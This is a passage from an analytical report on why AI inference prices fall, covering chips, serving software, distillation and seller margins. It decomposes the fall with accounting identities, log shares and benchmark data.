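| Treatment of uncertain capability | Annual fall in logs, all benchmarks | Annual fall in logs, six removed |
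|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 (1.7-fold) | 0.34 (1.4-fold) |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average of similar models | 0.75 (2.1-fold) | 0.35 (1.4-fold) |
| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 (2.4-fold) | 0.38 (1.5-fold) |

The rate roughly halves under the second and third treatments. Under the first, which Zhu chose in advance, the change is smaller and could be due to chance.

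The rate changes because the index gives each gain in capability a money value, based on how much more the better models on the market cost. Measured without the flagged benchmarks, models still improved about as much over the eighteen months. But under the second and third treatments, the price difference for each step in capability was only about half as large, so the same improvement was worth about half as much.

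Epoch doesn't put a money value on capability, so contamination would affect its 13-fold rate through the models that set the lowest cost at each score. Luna also scores higher than o3 on an index of dozens of benchmarks, so leaked GPQA questions are unlikely to explain much of the 725-fold fall between them.

Epoch AI's 2025 data allow a rough check for contamination across a wider set of models. One of the six benchmarks was LMSys Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on answers to their own questions, so it has no fixed answer key to leak. Epoch's first and last prices imply that the price of matching GPT-4 on the Arena fell about 56-fold a year between March 2023 and October 2024. The same calculation for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond gives 27-fold. If contamination had caused most of the apparent fall, the price should have fallen more slowly on the Arena than on GPQA,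 but it fell faster. The Arena is an imperfect check, though, because votes can reward a pleasing style as well as correct answers.

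## How can the fall be divided among causes?

The price of an answer depends on how many tokens the model processes, how much computation each token takes, what the seller pays for that computation, and how much the seller adds on top. These quantities multiply:

price per question = tokens per question × computation per token × cost per unit of computation ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Everything before the division sign is the direct cost of serving the question. Gross margin is the share of the price left after that cost. At a 60% margin the cost is 40% of the price, so an answer that costs 4 cents to serve sells for 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 cents. The margin is negative if a company uses investors' money to sell below cost. At a −100% margin the cost is twice the price, so the same answer sells for 4 ÷ 2 = 2 cents.

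The equation is an accounting identity, which means that it holds by definition. (It simplifies a little, because input tokens usually cost less to process than output tokens.) It is useful here because nearly every proposed cause of the fall acts through one of its terms:

| Term | Causes that lower it |
|---|---|
| Tokens per question | Training that rewards short reasoning; lower reasoning settings |
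| Computation per token | Smaller models; distillation; mixture of experts; better training data and model design |
| Cost per unit of computation | Cheaper chips and electricity; serving software that gets more out of each chip |
| Gross margin | Competition, including from open models; the end of an early premium; investor subsidies |

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguish the amount of computation per token from the cost of that computation. A model's parameters are the numerical settings that training adjusts, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. The number of calculations per token and the amount of data the chip must fetch from memory both grow in proportion to the number of active parameters. Distillation and mixture of experts reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given quality. Other techniques,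 such as storing intermediate results for reuse, make a model of a given size cheaper to run.

The table has no row for training aimed at benchmarks, although its effect would appear in the identity as a saving in computation per token. The cost of training is also missing. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it matches a larger one but costs less to run. The identity then includes the saving on each answer but not the extra money spent on training.

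### From factors to shares

The following figures are invented, but they show how the terms combine:

| | At the start | A year later | Fall | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2-fold | 27% |
| Calculations per token | 200 billion | 50 billion | 4-fold | 55% |
| Cost of a billion billion calculations | $2.00 | $1.60 | 1.25-fold | 9% |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% | 1.25-fold | 9% |
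| Price per question | $0.002 | $0.00016 | 12.5-fold | 100% |

The margin contributes a factor of 1.25 because the share of the price that covers costs rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Multiplying the four factors gives the total fall, 2 × 4 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 12.5.

Percentage savings can't be used to divide this fall among its causes, since savings of 50%, 75%, 20% and 20% add up to 165%. Dollar savings are not much better, because they depend on the order of the changes. Halving the number of tokens saves the customer $0.001, more than half of the total saving, if it happens first, but only $0.00016, or 9% of the total, if it happens last, when each token is already cheap.

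Logarithms avoid both problems because they turn multiplication into addition. Halving the number of tokens takes 0.69 off the natural logarithm of the price, whenever it happens. The whole 12.5-fold fall takes off 2.53, so the log share of the tokens is 0.69 ÷ 2.53, or 27%.

A log share can be negative. If the newer model had needed twice as many tokens instead of half as many, the price would have fallen only 3.1-fold. The tokens' share would then be −61%, and the other shares would add up to 161%.

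A cause's share can also depend on what the total measures. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested small models on chips of different ages and found that accuracy per watt of power rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule of energy rose 18-fold, because the newer chips also finish sooner, which raises their factor to 5.9. The models' factor is 3.1 in both cases, but their log share is 68% of the gain per watt and 39% of the gain per joule.

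The terms can affect each other too. A smaller model may need to reason for longer to reach the same score, which cancels part of the saving from its size. Cheaper chips may lead a company to offer longer reasoning. Log shares describe how the terms changed together but can't show what would have happened if one had stayed the same.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders can't observe most of the terms. Customers of closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, see the number of tokens and the price per token. That price combines the computation per token, the cost of that computation and the company's margin, which companies rarely publish separately. Zhu's finding that new models account for almost all of the fall in quality-adjusted prices doesn't show which terms fell, because a reduction in any of the four can make a new model cheaper.

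### Using open models to set margins aside

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson of MIT, avoids the problem by looking separately at open models. Competition keeps the prices of these models close to cost, so a fall in their prices should mostly reflect lower costs.

The researchers took the lowest token prices on archived pages from Artificial Analysis, between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded when running each model on a benchmark. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, and smaller samples for the mock mathematics papers and SWE-bench Verified. They then removed every model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, and fitted this equation to the rest:

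log price = constant + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

Logit(score) is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.1 for 75% and 2.2 for 90%. This scale suits benchmarks because scores tend to flatten near 100%, where each extra point takes much more computation. β₂ is the change in log price over a year at a fixed score, which the researchers convert into an annual factor.

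They fitted the equation to all the remaining models, and again to the open ones alone. Finally, they divided the results by 1.43 to take out the effect of cheaper hardware. The 90% intervals are in brackets:

| Annual fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock mathematics papers |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open models | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
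| Open models, after removing hardware | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |

The estimate of about 3-fold a year for algorithmic progress comes from the last row. SWE-bench Verified gave 4.7-fold for all models, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with no fall. The benchmark had too few open models for a separate estimate.

These results imply a different split on each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, hardware accounts for 21% of the fall in log terms, algorithms for 70%, and the difference between all models and open models for the remaining 9%. On the mathematics papers, the shares are 15%, 48% and 37%. If the difference between all models and open models comes from closed models' shrinking margins, competition mattered little on GPQA Diamond but a great deal on the mathematics papers. However, the intervals for the two groups overlap on both benchmarks, so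 the difference between them could also be due to chance.

Sorting models by score gives a clearer sign of competition. In the band between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, the lowest price among all models dropped suddenly, with no matching drop among open models. *The Price of Progress* suggests that competition may be the cause, which seems reasonable. The rate of the fall also varied between bands, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

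### What the 3-fold estimate includes

*The Price of Progress* describes algorithmic progress as a reduction in the calculations that a given problem requires, but it measures all technical progress apart from hardware. Because the study uses prices per question, its 3-fold figure includes any saving in tokens as well as in computation per token. It also includes better serving software. In the earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues mention better scheduling of requests and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision. Neither need reduce the number of calculations. Multiplying the 3-fold figure by separate factors for shorter answers or better serving software therefore counts those savings twice.

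The estimate from open models holds even if hosts earn a profit, as long as their margins didn't change between 2024 and 2025. If a host's margin stays at 30%, for example, its price falls exactly as fast as its cost. But if hosts cut their margins as more of them entered the market, some of the 3-fold fall came from competition, and algorithms contributed less.

The method also assumes that open and closed models improved at the same technical pace. *The Price of Progress* defends this assumption on the grounds that open models have trailed the leading closed ones by a few months. But that lag is in how well the models score, and the leading labs could still have found ways to cut costs that nobody else has. If so, part of the gap between closed and open models is technical, and the 3-fold figure is too low for closed models.

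The hardware adjustment contains a small error. *The Price of Progress* uses a factor of 1.43, based on a 30% annual fall in cost that it attributes to Epoch AI's study of chip launch prices. The title of that study refers to a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost, or a factor of 1.30. Using this factor would raise the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5-fold. A newer Epoch AI study, which finds that performance per dollar rose 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, would lower the estimate to 3.1-fold. The correction is small compared with the statistical intervals, which don't account for uncertainty about hardware.

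The choice of models matters more. When the researchers included every open model, not only those that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the price of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware adjustment alone. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or other abilities. The 3-fold rate therefore applies to the cheapest models for their score. Roodman's 13-fold rate does too, so the two can reasonably be compared.

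The LessWrong post used a different method and reached a wider range of estimates. It compared the mid-2025 token prices of open models released at different times. Hosts ran the old and new models on the same current hardware, so the comparison did not need adjusting for cheaper chips. A regression gave a fall of 3- to 4-fold a year, while following the cheapest model in each band of scores gave about 12-fold. These figures use prices per token, so unlike the later 3-fold figure, they leave out any change in the length of answers.

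*The Price of Progress* also notes that its result is similar to the 3.1-fold gain from better models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured. The similarity is misleading, because the 3.1-fold gain took two years, which is only about 1.8-fold a year. It is also a gain in ability at a given power, not a fall in the cost of a fixed score. The share of questions that the small models handled as well as a leading model rose from 23% to 71%.

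### Du's productivity residual

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes 103.7% of the fall in cost to a productivity residual and −0.9% to GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Du takes this to confirm that software and model design drive the decline and hardware does not.

The residual comes from a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957. Du writes the output of AI inference as

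Q = A × f(K, L, E)

where Q is the number of tokens produced per second at a given quality, K is chips, L is the work of engineers, E is energy, and A is the level of technology. Nobody can measure A directly. An economist measures how much output grew, subtracts the growth that the additional chips, labour and energy explain, and attributes the rest to A. If output grows 10-fold while the inputs together account for a 2-fold increase, A must have grown 5-fold.

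A share above 100% is possible because the other shares can be negative. Du's figure for GPUs means hardware made inference very slightly more expensive. The two figures add to 102.8%, so labour and energy presumably account for another −2.8%. Du doesn't show the calculation behind any share, which makes them hard to check.

A more basic problem with the interpretation is that Solow's method needs quantities of output and inputs, whereas Du's record of the decline consists of 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. The largest fall is 600-fold, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. A price includes the seller's margin, so an analysis that treats prices as costs includes any change in the margin in the residual.

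In the earlier example, a company cuts its price from 10 cents to 4 because of a rival, with no change in its technology. The whole cut comes from its margin. Hardware explains none of it, so the residual is 100%, and Du's reasoning would attribute all of it to software. A large residual is evidence that cheaper chips did little, but it doesn't show whether the cause was better software or a thinner margin.

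Other parts of the same paper suggest that margins did change. Du argues that the high prices of early reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost, because DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du also concludes that competition replaced technology as the main force on prices in May 2024. If this is right, some of the later fall came from lower margins, and it is wrong to attribute that part of the residual to software.

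Du does describe a real technical saving. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold compared with a hypothetical model that uses all 671 billion. But the saving on the price of a fixed score depends on how large an ordinary model would have to be to do equally well, and it is probably much less than 18-fold.

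The near-zero share for chips is doubtful as well. A 600-fold fall over four years and eight months is about 3.9-fold a year, so if chips had improved by 49% a year throughout, their log share would be 29%. Du may have counted the price of a chip, which has risen, instead of the price of a unit of computation, which has fallen, but this is only a guess without Du's calculation.

### A rough split of the 13-fold fall

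With a factor of 1.49 for chips and 3 for algorithms, the identity leaves an unexplained factor of

13 ÷ (1.49 × 3) = 2.9

The estimate for algorithms is the least certain part of this calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with a higher rate of 6-fold a year, which is midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the lowest and highest results in the LessWrong post.

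| | Factor | Log share | Factor if algorithms give 6-fold | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 | 16% | 1.49 | 16% |
| Algorithms, broadly defined | 3 | 43% | 6 | 70% |
| Unexplained | 2.9 | 42% | 1.45 | 15% |
| Whole fall | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

Doubling the algorithmic factor halves the unexplained factor and cuts the unexplained share of the fall from 42% to 15%. If the algorithmic factor were 8.7 a year, chips and algorithms would explain the whole fall. If it were 12, they would explain more than the whole fall, and something else, such as rising margins, would have to be pushing prices up. The statistical interval around the 3-fold estimate makes a similar difference. For GPQA Diamond, the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so the unexplained factor could range from 5.7 to 1.3.

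The three rates also come from different samples and periods. The 13-fold fall covers five benchmarks from 2023 to 2026. The 3-fold estimate comes from open models on two benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The chip figure covers all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Neither of the shorter periods includes the sharp fall in the cost of FrontierMath in mid-2026 or the price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna.

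This mismatch could account for most of the unexplained factor. In *The Price of Progress*, the total fall on GPQA Diamond was 5.3-fold a year, and hardware and algorithms explained all but a factor of 1.15. Replacing that total with 13-fold, and using the rounder figures for chips and algorithms, raises the unexplained factor to 2.9 without any new evidence about margins. The unexplained factor also varies with the kind of task. The same calculation leaves a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 for games, where Roodman and Bye report a 7- to 10-fold annual fall, and 3.6 to 4.3 for mathematics, where they report a 16- to 19-fold fall.

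The 2.9 may include both cuts in sellers' margins and technical savings that came faster for closed models than for open ones, including shorter answers, so it is not an estimate of how much sellers cut their margins. Training aimed at benchmarks could also contribute, if it helped the models in Epoch's data more than the open models in *The Price of Progress*.

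## How much comes from cheaper chips and better serving software?

Cheaper chips and better serving software together probably lower the cost of an answer about 2-fold a year, well short of 13-fold. Both reduce the same term of the identity, the cost of a unit of computation.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI's study of chip sales covers 24 AI chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

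performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units sold)

Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more. Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's performance. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

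Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. A trend line through all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Growth of 36% to 66% a year would account for 12% to 20% of a 13-fold annual fall in cost, measured on a log scale.

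Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips in the data. The gain came from newer chips, since existing ones hardly got cheaper. Epoch AI puts the price of the H100, the main chip of Nvidia's previous generation, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The Blackwell GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in 2025. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large margin.

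The timing of chip improvements is evidence against the theory that chips drive the fall in AI costs. In Epoch AI's older price data, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell about 300-fold between March 2023 and December 2024. Epoch's quarterly chip figures imply that chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold over the same period, which is 6% of the fall in log terms.

The study also has limits as a measure of inference costs. It uses peak performance from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. Its prices cover the chip but not the server, the building or the electricity. It also counts chips when companies sell them, whereas the whole installed fleet, including older chips, serves users.

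Epoch's table allows a rough correction for the last of these. If every chip sold since the start of 2023 was still running at the end of 2025, the fleet's performance per dollar of purchase price would have risen 1.8-fold in two years, or 35% a year, compared with 61% a year for newly sold chips. The fleet figure may be too low for the cheapest models, since a company can run those on its newest chips.

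### Memory matters more than arithmetic

Peak arithmetic speed can also understate how much chips have improved at inference, because generating text takes relatively little arithmetic and a lot of reading from memory. For each new token, the chip must read all the model's active parameters from memory, and it uses each one in only about two calculations.

A model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored at 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes (GB). Caballo Compute's *InferBench* lists Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, with 192 GB of memory that it can read at 8,000 GB a second. To generate one token, the chip must read all the parameters, which takes 17.5 milliseconds, and do about 140 billion calculations, which take less than a tenth of a millisecond at 2,250 trillion operations a second. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would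 save almost no time.

Serving many users at once puts the idle units to work. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of every conversation in the batch. Each conversation also needs some memory of its own, the key-value cache, where the chip keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it needn't recalculate them. Suppose this cache takes 0.5 GB per conversation and the chip rents for $5 an hour:

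| Conversations at once | Data read for each step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140.5 GB | 17.6 ms | 57 | 57 | $24.40 |
| 16 | 148 GB | 18.5 ms | 54 | 865 | $1.61 |
| 104 | 192 GB | 24 ms | 42 | 4,333 | $0.32 |

Batching 104 conversations cuts the cost 76-fold and slows each user's text by only about a quarter. That many conversations fill the memory, but the arithmetic would still take only 6.5 of the 24 milliseconds.

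If long reasoning raised the cache to 5 GB per conversation, only ten conversations would fit and the cost would rise to about $3.30 per million tokens. A model that thinks for longer can therefore cost more per token, as well as write more tokens. A chip with the same speed as the B200 but 288 GB of memory would hold 296 conversations with the smaller cache and write about 8,200 tokens a second, nearly twice as many as the B200. Each user's text would appear more slowly, at 28 tokens a second.

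Real systems show the same trade-off between cost and speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536, it generated 48,929 a second, 61 times as many, but only 32 per user. At the higher load, the slowest tenth of requests also waited more than nine seconds for a first token.

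The tokens in a large batch use different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, so the system must keep most of the model's parameters in memory. Operators spread a large model across many chips, which must then exchange data for every token. Fast links between the chips can therefore matter as much as the chips themselves.

### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates each chip by how much of a fixed workload it can serve, relative to one GB300. For AI agents, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, though it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Wiring also matters, since a GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity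 of a B300, which uses the same silicon but works in groups of eight.

Tests on real systems also show a large effect from memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis repeats its InferenceX benchmark as chips and software change. Its *InferenceX Research* compares the GB300, which has 288 GB of memory, with the slightly older GB200, which has 192 GB. At mid-range user speeds, the GB300 delivered 2.31 times the performance per dollar, although it cost 20% more to own and run.

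Peak performance per dollar reflects little of this improvement. A 25-fold gain per chip for agents doesn't necessarily mean the same gain for exam questions. An agent's conversation may exceed 100,000 tokens, which makes memory the main bottleneck, while a GPQA question is short and a cheap model's answer may be too. Epoch uses questions and puzzles to measure cost, so its figures probably reflect a smaller improvement.

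In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that total capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both increases come partly from buying more chips, which doesn't make an answer cheaper.

Chip prices show roughly how much of the growth came from buying more hardware. If a dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing power as a year earlier, the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity required 2.6 ÷ 1.49 = 1.74 times as many dollars' worth of chips. Dividing the 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity by 1.74 gives a 2.6-fold gain in inference capacity per dollar. In log terms, about 36% of the growth in agentic capacity came from buying more hardware, 26% from more arithmetic per dollar, and 37% from improvements in memory and communication that the arithmetic figures don't include.

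This split combines a trend from 2023 to 2025 with a single, more recent year, and it uses two slightly different measures of computing power. Using the fleet's 35% a year instead of 49% would make the gain per dollar 2.4-fold. Either way, hardware could have contributed at most about 2.6-fold in a typical year, and that much only for work that resembles an agent's.

### How serving software lowers the cost

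Batching saves a lot of money, but it helps lower costs each year only if batches keep growing. More customers or more free memory make larger batches possible.

Lower-precision arithmetic is one such method. If the 70-billion-parameter model stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, the parameters take up 35 GB. The B200 then has room for 314 conversations instead of 104, so it generates three times as many tokens a second at the same speed for each user. Chips built for lower-precision numbers also do the arithmetic faster. GMI Cloud cautions that 4-bit arithmetic helps only if the chip supports it, the serving software uses it, and the model remains accurate enough at the lower precision. A model that gets more questions wrong at 4 bits may no longer reach the target score, and then its lower cost doesn't reduce the cost of reaching that score.

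Cache reuse saves work between requests. An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, and most of that history hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware by replaying agent sessions in which the system takes the earlier turns from the cache and processes only the new tokens. The system has to store very large caches, in slower memory if necessary, and SemiAnalysis explains that it also has to send each request to a chip that already holds the right cache.

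Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300 chips for eight hours. When the system could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to choose a workload that benefits from it. Shared storage would also save little on Epoch's benchmarks, whose questions have at most a few standard instructions in common.

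Speculative decoding is the technique behind OpenAI's helper model, which drafts tokens for the main model to check. Checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip reads the main model's parameters only once. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being right, given that those before it were, the expected number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4

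The 1 is a token the main model produces itself, and each later term is the chance that the draft has been right up to that point. The actual saving is smaller, because the helper takes time to run and a large batch may leave few idle arithmetic units to check the draft. OpenAI's gain of just over 15% came from improving a helper model it already used, so it doesn't measure the full benefit.

Operators can also use separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it must write the answer one step at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. When one chip does both jobs, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating the jobs avoids this delay and lets the operator tune each group for its own work. According to *InferenceX v2*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek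 all do this in production.

Splitting isn't always best, however. Nexithon Technologies reports that the developers of TaiChi, a serving system, found that shared chips do better when users need the first token quickly, and separate groups do better when the rest of the answer must arrive quickly. By combining the two arrangements, TaiChi served up to 40% more requests on time than the best system using only one.

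### The same chip with newer software

Measurements on unchanged hardware show how much all this software work adds up to, but they disagree widely:

| Who measured | What changed | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | Software on the B200 | 6 months | 1.09-fold |
| SemiAnalysis | Nvidia's serving software | About 4 months | 2-fold, at some user speeds |
| Nvidia | Nvidia's serving software on the GB200 | 4 months | Up to 5-fold, for fast responses |

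The cloud company Lambda found the smallest gain when it compared results on MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites the SemiAnalysis figure, and DataCentreNews UK reports Nvidia's figure. The larger gains apply only at particular user speeds, and Nvidia chose which speed to publicise. A provider that already ran its chips at a more economical speed would have gained less.

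Performance on a new model can improve even faster. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a large open model from its release day and reported a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. That gain reflects how poorly the software handled the model on the first day more than it reflects progress over a year.

Suppose every new model starts at a third of the speed that good software could achieve and reaches full speed after two months. Software would triple each model's output over those two months, but next year's model, once tuned, would be no cheaper to serve than this year's. Because this gain repeats with each model and doesn't accumulate, compounding it into an annual rate would be a mistake.

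Better software can still get more out of existing chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, raised the peak output of a DeepSeek model on B200 chips to three times what vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, achieved. This is doubleAI's test of its own product. The leading labs write their own serving software, so they have probably made some of the same savings already.

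Lambda's 9% in six months compounds to about 1.2-fold a year. OpenAI's two measured improvements combine to about 1.4-fold. A range of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year is therefore reasonable for mature serving software, though it is based on data from two companies. Software may well have improved faster in 2023 and 2024, when serving large models was newer.

### Rising rents in 2026

Many companies rent their chips, so better hardware lowers their costs only if rents don't rise to match. For a time, rents fell. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* describes H100 rental as dramatically cheaper by late 2025 than at the chip's launch in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the chip's purchase price fell only 13% between 2023 and 2025, so most of renters' savings probably came from greater supply and competition among cloud companies.

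The trend reversed in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that H100 rents had risen 40%, and attributed the rise to surging demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) found that the B200's short-term rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April.

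Chip rental prices rose again in the autumn. Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October, according to Scott's *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). IntuitionLabs found that the cloud provider Runpod had raised its hourly H100 rate from $3.29 to $3.99 since August, and that Lambda listed the chip at $3.99, up from $2.99 in 2025. An H100 does as many calculations an hour as before, so Lambda's increase made each calculation 33% more expensive. List prices may overstate what customers pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the median advertised rate in mid-October at $3.53, which is $0.79 above the transaction price.

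Newer chips still make inference cheaper, but their owners keep part of the savings. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimated the B300's rent in late November at $10.85 an hour, about four times the H100's October transaction price. That rent would be too high for 2.5 times the arithmetic alone, but if a GB300 in a large rack has 25 times the H100's inference capacity, a B300 in a group of eight has about 13 times. A renter who moves from the H100 to the B300 would then pay about 3.3 times less for the same agentic work, rather than the 13 times less they would pay if the rents were equal. The rent comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different kinds of price data, six weeks apart.

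The shortage may continue. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies that own their chips or hold long contracts don't pay these higher rents directly, but when they use chips to serve cheap answers, they give up the chance to use them for something more profitable or rent them out.

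Cheaper computing is a poor explanation for the steep fall in FrontierMath costs that Epoch recorded in mid-2026, or for OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price, because chip rents were rising at both times.

### A range for chips and software together

Multiplying a factor for chips by one for software gives the combined effect:

| | Chips, per year | Serving software, per year | Combined | Log share of a 13-fold fall |
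|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.35 | 1.2 | 1.6-fold | 19% |
| Middle | 1.49 | 1.4 | 2.1-fold | 29% |
| High | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.6-fold | 50% |

The low case uses the fleet's performance per dollar, and the high case assumes that Epoch's benchmarks gained as much from better memory and communication as agents did. The 3-fold estimate for algorithms in *The Price of Progress* already includes serving software, so only the chip factor can be combined with it.

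Comparing two estimates favours the lower half of the range. The regression in the LessWrong post by Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better models alone cut token prices 3- to 4-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* found a total fall of 4.6-fold a year for open models on GPQA Diamond. If answers stayed about the same length, that leaves only 1.2- to 1.5-fold a year for chips and software. The statistical intervals are wide, so this is a weak test, but a contribution of 3.6-fold would be hard to reconcile with these estimates.

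Better chips and serving software should make an unchanged model cheaper to run, yet Zhu's matched-model index fell only 7% a year. Sellers may have kept some of the savings, rising rents may have offset others, and companies have little reason to update the price of a model that few people still use. But if serving costs had been falling nearly 4-fold a year, competing hosts of the same open model would probably have cut its price by much more than 7% a year.

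This evidence best supports an estimate that cheaper chips and better serving software cut the cost about 2-fold a year, roughly a quarter of the total fall in log terms. Better models, shorter answers and lower margins would then account for the remaining factor of about 6.5 a year.

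## How much comes from smaller and better-trained models?

Better models probably cut the computation needed per token about 3-fold a year at a fixed score, which is more than cheaper chips and better serving software contribute together. The evidence is less direct, though, because companies seldom publish the size of their cheap closed models.

For each token, a model does about two calculations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

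calculations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A model does about two calculations per active parameter for each token, so one with 7 billion active parameters does about 14 billion, a tenth as many as one with 70 billion. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which is small for a short exam question but grows with the length of the text. Developers have several ways to match an earlier model's score with fewer active parameters.

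### Distillation

Distillation starts with a large model, the teacher, that already reaches the target score. The developer collects many questions, has the teacher answer them and discards the answers that fail a check. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, on the remaining answers.

In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text. A developer who owns the teacher can also record the probability that it gives to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

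loss = Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher ÷ p_student)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. A sentence from the web would supply only the word Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also carry the information that Sydney is the likeliest mistake, so the student can learn more from each example.

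A student model with 20 billion active parameters does a tenth of the calculations of a teacher model with 200 billion. The student is usually weaker, but it only has to reach the target score to lower the cost frontier.

Outsiders often have to guess whether a particular cheap model was distilled. Bojie Li (2026) notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the leading closed labs do not disclose parameter counts. Roodman and Bye do not give GPT-5.6 Luna's size or explain how OpenAI made it. Luna was likely distilled, because two larger models in the same family, Terra and Sol, could have served as teachers, but this is an inference unless OpenAI confirms it.

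### Mixture of experts

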